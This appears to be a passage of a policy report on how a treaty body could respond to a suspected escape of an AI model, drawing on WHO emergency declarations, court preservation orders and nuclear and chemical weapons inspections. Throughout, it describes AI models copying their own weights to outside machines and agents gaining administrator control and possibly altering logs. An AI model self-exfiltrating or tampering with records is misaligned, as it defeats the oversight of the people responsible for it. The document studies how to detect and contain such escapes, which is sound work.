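The FDA and the DMV can act on risk alone, while the European Commission also needs some evidence of a breach. A test based on risk alone would have a clear advantage for AI, because a regulator could stop a dangerous model before any breach, and nobody would have to establish whether the model or an engineer had started a transfer.

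The word "unreasonable" is hard to apply to a frontier model because nobody has agreed what level of risk is reasonable for one. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about this in the dispute over Fable 5. Drug reviewers, by contrast, can compare a new trial with decades of earlier ones and weigh the risk to patients against what the trial might achieve. Without an agreed baseline for AI, a decision under a risk test would depend on what the official in charge feared most.

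A treaty on red lines already provides a baseline by defining the prohibited conduct. Its body could sensibly follow the EU in requiring a prima facie breach and a risk of irreparable harm. It could then use the NRC's definition of adequate evidence to set how strong the initial evidence of a breach must be. The body should not, however, copy the EU's timetable.

### Why these pauses are tolerable

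Prior licensing largely explains why some regulators can order a pause quickly. A drug company, a nuclear plant and a driverless-taxi operator all need permission before they start, so the regulator already has a file on the activity and knows whom to call. The company has also accepted in advance that it may have to stop. The European Commission, by contrast, does not license messaging apps. It had to establish Meta's market position and the importance of WhatsApp to rivals from scratch, which helps explain why its order took months.

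Inspection and reporting also help, because they catch some false alarms before a regulator orders a pause and show when it can safely lift one. The NRC's resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants can often check an allegation the same day. Sponsors must tell the FDA within seven days about unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions to a drug.

The hazards are also familiar. Doctors know what liver failure looks like, and engineers know how a reactor loses its cooling water, so a regulator can say fairly precisely what the company has to fix. The regulator also knows what a safe pause involves, such as parking a taxi or continuing to cool a reactor after shutting it down.

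AI regulation mostly lacks the first two. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train a frontier model, and no regulator has resident inspectors at a developer's offices. The outside investigators at OpenAI arrived only after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Even with the Commission's powers under the AI Act and California's reporting duties, an official who received an allegation today would usually start with much less information than the NRC has about a nuclear plant.

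An inspector would know some of what to look for from laboratory tests of replication, but no standard test can show that the danger has passed. A pause is therefore harder to lift than to impose. A developer might fix the reported fault and still be unable to show that its model was safe, just as a drug sponsor would be stuck if the FDA could not say which study it wanted.

These gaps could justify a lower threshold for AI regulators, because they will rarely have good evidence in time, or a higher one, because they cannot easily spot a false alarm. The argument for a higher threshold is more convincing for a full halt, since a regulator with no file and no inspectors is the most likely to be wrong. A lower threshold is easier to defend for narrower measures that the regulator can reverse within days. Licensing and inspection would ease the conflict by improving the evidence.

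In the invented case, the FDA's approach would favour State A, because State B's developer has the missing information and a hold could last until it handed over its logs. But a drug sponsor takes on the duty to supply information when it applies to run a trial, and State B's developer made no such application. If missing information were enough to justify a pause, any state could halt a rival's model by making an accusation that the rival could refute only with its private records.

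The NRC's standard would give the developer more protection. A cautious person would want to question the insider before believing that the model acted by itself, so on day 0 the developer could fairly object that a full halt rested on an unfounded allegation.

The FDA can also impose a partial hold, which stops only part of a trial, such as the highest dose. The treaty body could similarly block the model from sending large files to outside machines while still letting customers ask it questions. That would not stop any copies that had already escaped, but it would make another transfer harder while the body questioned the insider.

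## Declaring an international emergency before the facts are in

A treaty body would have no licensing file on State B's developer and would get most of its facts from State B. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has the same difficulty with disease. It cannot enter a country uninvited, and it has to decide whether to warn the world while laboratories are still confirming the first cases. The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has joined, set out how it decides.

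### From a first report to a declaration

A government that detects an unusual outbreak must assess it and, if it may amount to an international emergency, notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as the press or another government. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the country concerned to verify it, and the country has 24 hours to reply and pass on the information it has. Countries sometimes miss that deadline. For example, WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and China answered on 3 January.

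WHO can offer to help assess an outbreak on site, but the country can decline. If the risk is great enough, WHO may then tell other governments what it knows. WHO has no equivalent of the special inspections that some arms-control treaties provide for.

The Director-General, WHO's elected head, decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", and can declare one without finding that anyone has broken a rule. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response.

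The Director-General must first consult the affected country. If the country agrees, the Director-General can declare the emergency at once and then ask an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they haven't agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General must get the committee's views before deciding. The committee only advises, as WHO's *Final Statement on the 8th meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) makes clear.

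After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. They are not binding and lapse after three months unless he renews them. He must also consider whether a less restrictive measure would give enough protection.

Amendments agreed in 2024 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", and took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. This level covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid, coordinated international action. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, though seven of them did so only because their parliaments had to approve them first.

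### What WHO knew when it acted

The table lists six of WHO's declarations.

| Emergency and date declared | What WHO knew | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu, 25 April 2009 | Hundreds of pneumonia cases and dozens of suspected deaths in Mexico, a few confirmed cases in the United States | In favour |
| Ebola in West Africa, 8 August 2014 | Over 1,700 cases and 900 deaths in four countries | In favour |
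| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China | Split on 23 January, in favour a week later |
| Mpox, 23 July 2022 | Over 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, five deaths | No consensus |
| Mpox, 14 August 2024 | Over 15,000 cases and 500 deaths in Congo that year, and a new strain in neighbouring countries | In favour |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda, 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths | Had not yet met, in favour on 19 May |

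The H1N1 virus proved milder than people had feared. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised WHO, among others, for wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Much of the anger was about a second step in June 2009, when WHO declared a pandemic under a separate scale it then used. Some European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect automatically when it did so, and they ended up with large stocks of unused doses. The emergency declaration in April did much less damage because it didn't oblige anyone to buy anything.

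WHO was late to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, but WHO waited until August. The epidemic infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,000, according to Axadle's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response*. Nobody can say how many of those deaths a declaration in April would have prevented.

The committee split roughly evenly on 23 January 2020 over whether to declare COVID-19 an emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited to declare one until it met again on 30 January. Confirmed cases rose that week from about 580 to about 7,800, though some of the increase came from faster testing. It is unclear how much the delay mattered, since many governments did little in February even after the declaration. In 2022 Tedros declared mpox an emergency even though nine committee members opposed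 doing so and six supported it.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

In 2026 Tedros became the first Director-General to declare an international emergency before the committee had met, according to WHO (2026). He could do so because the Regulations allow it when the countries concerned agree, and the health ministers of Congo and Uganda had been consulted.

The few confirmed cases pointed to a larger outbreak. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported that eight of the first 13 samples from Congo had tested positive. When most of a small sample is positive, testing has probably reached only a fraction of the patients. Two people who had travelled from Congo had also fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link between them, which suggested that many more people were infected in Congo. Similarly, an investigator who found two copies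 of an AI model on unconnected networks could reasonably suspect that there were more.

WHO's statement first listed a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test was negative and WHO corrected the statement the same day. The declaration remained in force because it did not depend on that case. An adjudicating body that acts on early evidence should likewise list the facts it relies on, so that everyone can see whether the order still stands if one proves false.

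Tedros declared the emergency two days after Congo announced the outbreak, yet the outbreak became the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. By mid-November it had infected more than 11,300 people and killed 5,500, growing at about twice the rate of the West African epidemic over its first six months. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, no vaccine existed for this species of Ebola, and fighting kept health workers away from patients. WHO was also short of money, having lost about 21% of its budget, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). Declaring the emergency quickly could not make up for these problems. dpa-AFX's *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026) reported that the emergency remained in force in late November.

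### One alarm or several levels

For most of the Regulations' history, WHO could declare an international emergency but had no formal alert for an outbreak that was serious but still mostly regional. In June 2019 the committee considered an earlier Ebola outbreak in Congo, which had just reached Uganda. It called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but advised that it did not meet all the criteria for an international one, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*. WHO declared an international emergency a month later.

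The 2024 amendments did not fill that gap, because governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events below the emergency threshold and added the pandemic emergency above it. The new level did help WHO explain itself in May 2026, when the committee rated the risk as high in the region but low globally. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* could describe the emergency as WHO's second-highest level of alert.

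For AI, the lower alarm level matters more. A body with only one level would hesitate to use it for an unexplained transfer of a large file, although that is when action is easiest. With two levels, it could use the lower one for a suspected escape, which would require companies to keep records and answer questions, and the higher one for evidence that copies are running outside the developer's control. Officials might choose the lower level to avoid an argument and never raise it, so each level needs its own written criteria and a review date.

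### Experts or one official

A single official can act faster than a committee and is easier to hold responsible. In 2026, acting first gained only two days, since the committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros. Two days is a modest advantage for Ebola, but if an AI model's copies doubled every day, there would be four times as many by then.

The Director-General also faces political pressure, because he needs governments to elect him, fund his agency and let his staff into their countries. Experts are a useful check on that pressure, provided people trust them. During the H1N1 emergency, WHO kept the committee members' names secret, which made later complaints about ties to drug companies more damaging. Conflicts of interest would be a worse problem in AI, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. A panel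 judging one developer might consist largely of its former employees and its competitors.

An AI treaty could let one official declare an emergency immediately but have the declaration lapse unless independent experts confirmed it within, say, three days. WHO's rules do not require such confirmation, so if the committee had disagreed in May 2026, Tedros could have kept the emergency in force.

### How travel bans punish the countries that report

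Tedros thanked Congo and Uganda for their frankness, and WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, warning that closures push people towards unmonitored crossings and hamper the response. The next day the United States suspended entry for foreign nationals who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to the CDC (2026), the US public health agency, although WHO's declaration did not cover South Sudan. The CDC was still renewing the order in October. Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain followed with bans, according to *Countries Expand Travel Restrictions Amid Rising Ebola Threat* (2026).

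The bans affected countries that had not imposed them. Polity's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reported that the Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, near Kampala, because some countries' rules also applied to crew who had passed through the airport. Congo's health minister called the restrictions discriminatory but admitted that his country's first response had been inadequate, according to The Washington Times (2026).

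A government with a suspected outbreak can see all this and may wait for one more test before notifying WHO. The Regulations let countries go beyond WHO's advice, and WHO cannot penalise those that do so without good reason. There is some case for letting countries go further, since a government is responsible for its own population and may not trust an agency that has been late before.

State B would have a similar reason to keep quiet about an escape. If it reported one, other countries might block every AI product from its companies, and their rivals would gain the customers. A treaty could weaken that reason by limiting what other members may do to a state that reports promptly. For example, it could allow them to block the suspect model but not the developer's other products. It should also treat concealment as a separate breach, so that a state would face consequences for hiding an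 escape.

### What a declaration can do without binding force

WHO's recommendations are not binding, although the Regulations are, as are the provisional measures of the International Court of Justice. The recommendations still influence governments that want to act. WHO advised Congo and Uganda to consider postponing mass gatherings, and within three days Uganda had postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract two million people. A declaration also draws attention and money, although the $3.9 million that WHO had released from its emergency fund by 20 May was small for an outbreak of this size.

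Declaring an emergency has some automatic legal effects. WHO must normally keep confidential what a country tells it, but once it declares an emergency it can share that information with other countries. It must also assess the need for medicines and vaccines and help countries obtain them. The same declarations would trigger some duties under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025. That treaty is not yet in effect because, according to WHO (2026), governments were still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits derived from them in July 2026.

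### The US-China incident channel

The closest thing to an international alarm for AI is a plan by the United States and China to warn each other of incidents. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

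Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about when a government should use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's test is better for stopping an escape early, but it could produce so many alerts that officials ignore them.

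Triolo also said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might learn of an incident no earlier than the victim does, and a hotline would not help.

The channel could be most useful for preventing retaliation. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The affected country may be unable to tell which it is facing, so a prompt call admitting to an accident could stop it from treating the accident as an attack. But neither country can check the other's account, and no third party can do it for them. Triolo noted that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

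### An alarm that starts duties automatically

An AI treaty could require companies to preserve records whenever an international emergency is declared. Unlike an order against a named company, this would work even when nobody yet knew who was responsible, as after the Hugging Face attack. Declaring an emergency then could have required every large AI developer and cloud provider to keep its logs from the days of the attack. Each would have needed some extra storage, but none would have been accused of anything.

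Inspections are harder to justify on this basis, because searching dozens of companies for one culprit would expose many secrets. The alarm could instead require each company to answer a few specific questions within 24 hours, such as whether any of its systems had connected to the affected machines. Inspectors would need a separate order to enter a particular company, based on evidence about that company.

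Declaring an emergency should never automatically halt an AI system. The H1N1 vaccine contracts show the risk of letting an early warning trigger expensive commitments that nobody reconsiders. If a declaration also shut down models, the official responsible would wait for strong evidence, and there would be no early warning.

In the invented case, State B denies everything, so the official could not use WHO's fastest procedure. The official would have to ask State B to verify the allegation, wait up to 48 hours for agreement and then convene the experts, so an alarm would come on about day 3. Until then, the developer would continue its routine deletion of old logs. The preservation duty should therefore begin when the official asks State B for verification on day 0, before anyone has decided whether to raise an alarm.

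## Preserving weights, logs and checkpoints

Preservation usually comes first because it burdens the developer least and every later step depends on it. Even a body deciding whether to lift a halt needs to know what the model was like before anyone complained. Preservation also helps an innocent developer, whose own logs may be the best proof that a suspected breach was only an engineer moving a backup. A duty to keep records from day 0 only works if the developer knows which records to keep.

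### What to keep

| Record | Usual holder | What it can help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Whether the model can copy itself, and whether a file on an outside server is the same model |
| Checkpoints | Developer | Which version existed on the night of the transfer, and what the developer has changed since |
| Training logs | Developer | Which tasks and rewards the developer used in training, and when |
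| Access logs | Developer | Which account or program opened the weights file |
| Agent transcripts (step-by-step records of what an AI agent did) | Developer | Which commands the model issued, and what led up to them |
| Monitoring alerts | Developer | When staff had a warning, and how they responded |
| Billing records | Cloud provider | Who rented the outside machines, and whether those machines could run the model |
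| Network records | Cloud provider and developer | When the file moved, how large it was, and whether anything similar moved on |

In the invented case, the access logs and transcripts matter most because they could show whether the model or a person started the transfer. Either record alone may be inconclusive. If the logs show that an engineer's account opened the weights file at 2 am, the model may have been using the engineer's password. A transcript containing the copying command from the same minute would remove most of the doubt.

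The developer's records may also be unreliable. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over some of the company's research systems, and an agent with that control might be able to alter or delete the logs stored there. The cloud provider should therefore keep its own records, even where they duplicate the developer's, because anyone who tampered with one set would probably not have access to the other.

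### How much storage this takes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A checkpoint from the middle of training can be much larger, because resuming training requires more than the weights. Training software commonly keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that guide the next adjustment, at 4 bytes apiece. Together with the original 2 bytes, the total is 14 bytes per weight, or up to 16 if the checkpoint also includes the latest adjustment signals.

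The sizes below are illustrations based on round numbers.

| Material | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| One full checkpoint | 1 trillion weights at 16 bytes | 16 TB |
| 100 full checkpoints | 100 times 16 TB | 1,600 TB (1.6 petabytes) |
| Network records | 1 billion connections at 100 bytes | 0.1 TB |
| Customer conversations | 20 billion at 10,000 bytes | 200 TB |

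At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the hundred checkpoints would cost $32,000 a month, which is very little for a company that trains models of this size. To reduce the storage needed, the order could, for example, require the company to keep five checkpoints in full and only the weights from the other 95, which would take 270 TB. Inspectors need only the weights to test how a version behaves, and need the rest of the checkpoint only to resume or replay training.

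The network records are tiny by comparison. Customer conversations take up more space, but the main objection to keeping them is privacy.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. They say, among other things, that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and they wanted its output logs as evidence. OpenAI normally purges a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it.

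In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in New York, refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation". She asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the deleted chats and, if not, "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". By May OpenAI still had not told her whether it would keep the chats without an order, and the publishers had suggested that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

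According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and many businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with contracts under which OpenAI stores nothing. OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

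In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users, some of whom had shared intimate or confidential information, and would take months of engineering time. It also said that a court needs a "substantial basis" to believe preservation will be useful. OpenAI already held tens of billions of conversations, and the publishers had no evidence that the deleted ones contained more of their articles.

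Wang had addressed that last point on 16 May, when she refused to reconsider the order. She imagined someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did this, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying.

OpenAI was right that nobody had shown such users existed, but once the chats were gone, nobody could have checked. A random sample of the deleted chats would have answered the question with far less intrusion. If one in 1,000 contained a copied article, a sample of 100,000 would include about 100 such chats, enough for a useful comparison with the chats that users had kept. Wang invited proposals for limiting the order or testing whether the two groups differed, but OpenAI's broad duty to preserve chats lasted until 26 September.

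The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) then ended OpenAI's general duty to keep preserving chats, with the agreement of both sides. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified.

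A sample of records would not be enough to investigate an alleged escape, because the escape may consist of a single transfer, which the sample would almost certainly miss. The treaty body should instead require every record from a limited set of machines and dates. It could exclude customers' chats unless the transfer began in a customer's session, so the privacy objection would be much weaker than in OpenAI's case.

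### The order to keep Grok's records

The European Commission has ordered preservation before opening an investigation. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X asked its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. At least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

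On 8 January 2026 the European Commission told X to retain all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. This extended an earlier order, described in EUbusiness' 2025 article *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act*, about X's recommender algorithms, the software that chooses what users see. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* called the new order a preventive measure and noted that there was no investigation yet. The Commission opened one 18 days after the order, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026).

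The Commission probably relied on Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission make very large platforms retain any documents it considers necessary to assess their compliance. This is a monitoring power, and the passage on retention contains no mention of a suspected breach. But the article would cover an AI developer only if it runs a very large platform or search engine.

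The fixed end date is a weakness because the retention order could expire before the investigation ends. On 3 December 2026, with four weeks left on the order, Vergnolle still described the investigation as undecided. The Commission can presumably extend the order again, but it will lapse if the Commission forgets. A treaty body's order should last until the body lifts it, with a review every few months so that the developer does not have to store the records forever.

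### When the court doesn't trust the company

OpenAI and X both kept their own records, but in England a court that expects someone to destroy evidence can send other people to secure it. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025*, made by the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025), set out the current powers. A search order requires the respondent to let a search party into premises to preserve evidence. An imaging order lets an independent IT expert copy the contents of devices and online accounts.

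Courts often make these orders without warning the respondent, so the rules add safeguards. The applicant must explain on oath why it needs the order, including how likely the material is to disappear without it. A supervising solicitor from outside the applicant's law firm normally delivers the order in person. The applicant usually has to promise to pay for losses the order causes if the court later requires it. The court also gives the respondent a date for a second hearing.

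Judges now prefer copying a respondent's records, known as imaging, to searching for them. *Search and imaging orders*, by Jennings, de Jongh and Oakley, reports that Lord Justice Arnold said in a 2020 case that a court willing to order imaging should presume a traditional search unnecessary. The applicant cannot look at the copies without the court's permission, which the court considers at the second hearing, where the respondent can object (Griffin Law, *Imaging orders*). A treaty body could likewise copy the developer's records on day 0 and decide later who may read them.

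Imaging would be slow at an AI developer, though. Jennings and colleagues, who supervise these orders, report that copying usually takes at least a few hours and can take several days, and that the standard order bars the respondent from the devices and accounts until it is finished. Locking a developer out while an expert copied petabytes would in effect halt its work. Jennings and colleagues suggest a "litigation hold", a setting in office software that prevents deletion while employees keep working. A developer's log storage would need something similar.

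### What it means to freeze a model

English courts also make freezing orders, which stop a defendant from hiding or spending assets that may be needed to pay a judgment. 2TG's *A Practical Guide to Freezing Orders* (2025) lists four conditions. The applicant must have a serious issue to be tried, the respondent must own or control assets, there must be a real risk that the respondent will dissipate them, and the order must be just and convenient.

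Under a freezing injunction, the respondent can still keep up normal spending and pay reasonable legal costs, and the applicant gains no rights over the money, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The freezing injunction at 50*. Applicants have to start from a standard text, HMCTS's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025). In *Hamza Lakhany v Danyaal Hasan*, a 2025 High Court case, an order that did not use this text caused difficulties because it had no date for a further hearing and no exception for living or legal expenses.

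An order to "freeze" a model could require the developer to store it and stop running it, which is a halt and needs the evidence required for a halt. It could instead bar the developer from moving, copying or altering the weights while customers continue to use the model.

Even the second version could stop the service if the treaty body worded it carelessly. A developer runs a model by loading its weights into the memory of many chips, and copies them to more machines when demand rises. A literal ban on copying would forbid both. The order should list the machines on which copying may continue. It should also let the developer change the running model to fix a safety fault, as long as the developer keeps the old version. A treaty could include a standard text with these exceptions, so that nobody has to draft them in a hurry.

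### Fingerprints, sealed copies and split keys

A cryptographic fingerprint lets the treaty body check that a file has not changed without seeing its contents. The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file, 64 characters long in one common version. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single weight produces a different one. The developer sends the codes on day 0, and an inspector who later gets access to the files recalculates them to see whether they match.

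A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one the developer fingerprinted, but that may have been the wrong file, and a dishonest developer could submit a harmless version from the start. If investigators recover a copy from an outside server, they can compare its fingerprint with the developer's. But if a thief or an agent had compressed the copy to fit a smaller machine, the fingerprints would differ even though the model was essentially the same, and an expert would have to compare the weights themselves.

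The treaty body can guard against later destruction by placing a sealed copy with a third party. The developer encrypts the copy, and the custodian stores it without the key needed to read it. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, sending the weights alone would take 27 minutes, and sending a hundred full checkpoints would take about 15 days, so the body should first ask for the versions closest to the alleged transfer.

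Several people should share the key, so that no one person holds all of it. One method divides it into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on the curve. Three points determine a curve of this type exactly. With only two, the curve could cross the axis at any height, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

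In the invented case, State A, State B, the developer, the treaty body and an independent expert could hold one share each, with any three shares enough to rebuild the key. State A would then need two other holders to open the file, and State B and its developer could not block access by themselves. The file could still be opened if two shares were lost. However, anyone who copies the rebuilt key can use it again, so the holders should rebuild it only on a machine with no outside connection.

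### Where preservation fails

An order cannot recover logs that have already been deleted. OpenAI normally deletes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and under its zero-retention contracts it never logs them. If the 30-day limit had applied to the agent's records in the Medicare breach, records from the first day could have been deleted 25 days before OpenAI found the breach. Some operators keep network logs for even less time. A treaty should therefore require developers to log access to weights before anyone complains, and to keep those logs for at least six months. These logs are small and contain little confidential customer information.

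Foreign cloud providers are harder to bind with an order. English rules let a court order disclosure from someone outside the case in certain proceedings, but its power over companies abroad is less clear. The standard freezing order contains a clause on third parties in other countries, and Mishcon de Reya's *Babanaft, legal expenses and asset disclosure* argues that those third parties cannot reasonably be expected to understand their position from it. A provider unsure of its duties may let its logs expire. Under a treaty, the body would direct its order to the state where the provider is based. If that state had not joined the treaty, the body could only ask the provider to keep the records. It should still ask, because keeping the records does not disclose them.

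The most serious objection is that preserving a dangerous model gives thieves something to steal. Each additional site adds risk. If the chance of theft were 1% a year at each site, independently, it would be about 3% a year across three. Encryption helps only while the key is stored elsewhere, and a thief who obtained both would cause the spread that the treaty is meant to prevent. The sealed copy should therefore stay on the developer's premises by default, with the fingerprints held elsewhere. Moving it to a custodian makes sense if there is reason to suspect tampering. Once the case is over, the body should have any extra copies destroyed.

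In the invented case, the treaty body could order State B on day 0 to make the developer stop deleting data from every system that could access the weights. The order would cover data from 30 days before the transfer onward. The developer would have 24 hours to send fingerprints of the weights and the nearest checkpoints. The cloud provider would keep its billing and network records and copy the contents of the receiving machines before anyone wiped them. None of this would require the developer to reveal its weights or interrupt its service, so State B would find it hard to give an innocent reason for refusing.

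## Getting inspectors in before ordering a halt

Preserved records are of no use to the treaty body until someone reads them, and no developer wants outsiders reading its records. Weapons treaties have rules for inspecting reluctant parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask a state for a special inspection when its nuclear records are inconsistent, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention one state can demand a challenge inspection of another. Neither power has a good record of getting inspectors in. North Korea refused the best-known special inspection, and no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection.

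### Special inspections

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their agreements with the agency follow a model text called INFCIRC/153, which limits routine inspections to agreed points and records. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA can go further if it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations, "not adequate" for it to do its job, even if it doesn't believe that the state has cheated.

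The threshold is low, but access is not automatic. Paragraph 77 requires the agency to consult the state at once and allows it to visit additional places only with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration, where each side has 30 days just to name an arbitrator. Paragraph 18 is faster because it lets the agency's Board of Governors decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay, whether or not arbitration has begun. If the state still refuses, inspectors have no right to force their way in, but the Board can report to the UN Security Council that the agency cannot verify where the material is.

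### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992, and inspections began in May. The government had declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said came from a single round of reprocessing (separating plutonium from used reactor fuel) in 1990. The make-up of plutonium depends on how the reactor used the fuel, so inspectors can check samples against the reactor's declared history. By July, they had found that the plutonium matched neither that history nor the waste from reprocessing. North Korea might have reprocessed fuel more than once and kept the rest of the plutonium. The agency could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

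Waste from the earlier rounds could have settled the matter. In September, officials briefly visited a building they suspected of holding it, but saw only the part above ground. Later information indicated a hidden lower level. North Korea refused a second visit because the site was military and the agency was using third-party information, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

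On 9 February 1993 the Director General formally requested access to that building and a second site. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and asked him to report back within a month. North Korea replied on 10 March that it was reserving its decision, citing a US-South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

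The inspectors never got into the two sites during those weeks, so the special inspection failed as a way of finding plutonium. The Board still made a formal finding 51 days after the request, because it only had to establish that North Korea had denied access it was obliged to give, which nobody could seriously dispute. It did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden anything. An AI treaty should likewise make refusing access a breach separate from the alleged escape.

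The finding's effect is harder to judge. In May, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, according to a report at the time by WISE, an anti-nuclear group. Inspectors were continuously present from 1994 under a deal with the United States, but the IAEA later acknowledged in a report that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The request forced governments to confront the problem, but it may also have pushed North Korea towards leaving the treaty.

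Other cases suggest that special inspections depend heavily on the state's attitude. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one, which confirmed that the old communist regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. Syria was hostile. It let inspectors visit a suspected reactor site once after Israel bombed it in 2007, then refused further access. The IAEA never invoked its special inspection power, although its Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. The agency may have expected Syria to refuse again without consequence, and by then Syria had cleared the site, so inspectors could expect to learn less from a visit.

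A 51-day wait was tolerable in 1993 because the waste would still be radioactive when inspectors arrived. If the number of copies of an AI model doubled every week, it would grow about 156-fold in that time.

### Challenge inspections hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the suspected state much less room to delay. Any member can request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, a committee of member states, vote to stop it as frivolous or abusive. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, has to vote for an inspection.

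The deadlines below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* and run from the team's arrival in the country. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for an AI developer.

| Latest time | At a suspected chemical weapons site | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The state learns which site the team will inspect | The developer learns which systems inspectors want to see |
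| 12 hours | The state starts recording vehicles that leave | The developer starts recording large outgoing transfers |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the proposed boundary or offers another | The two sides settle which machines and dates to cover |
| 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary and watches the exits itself | Inspectors watch outgoing traffic themselves |
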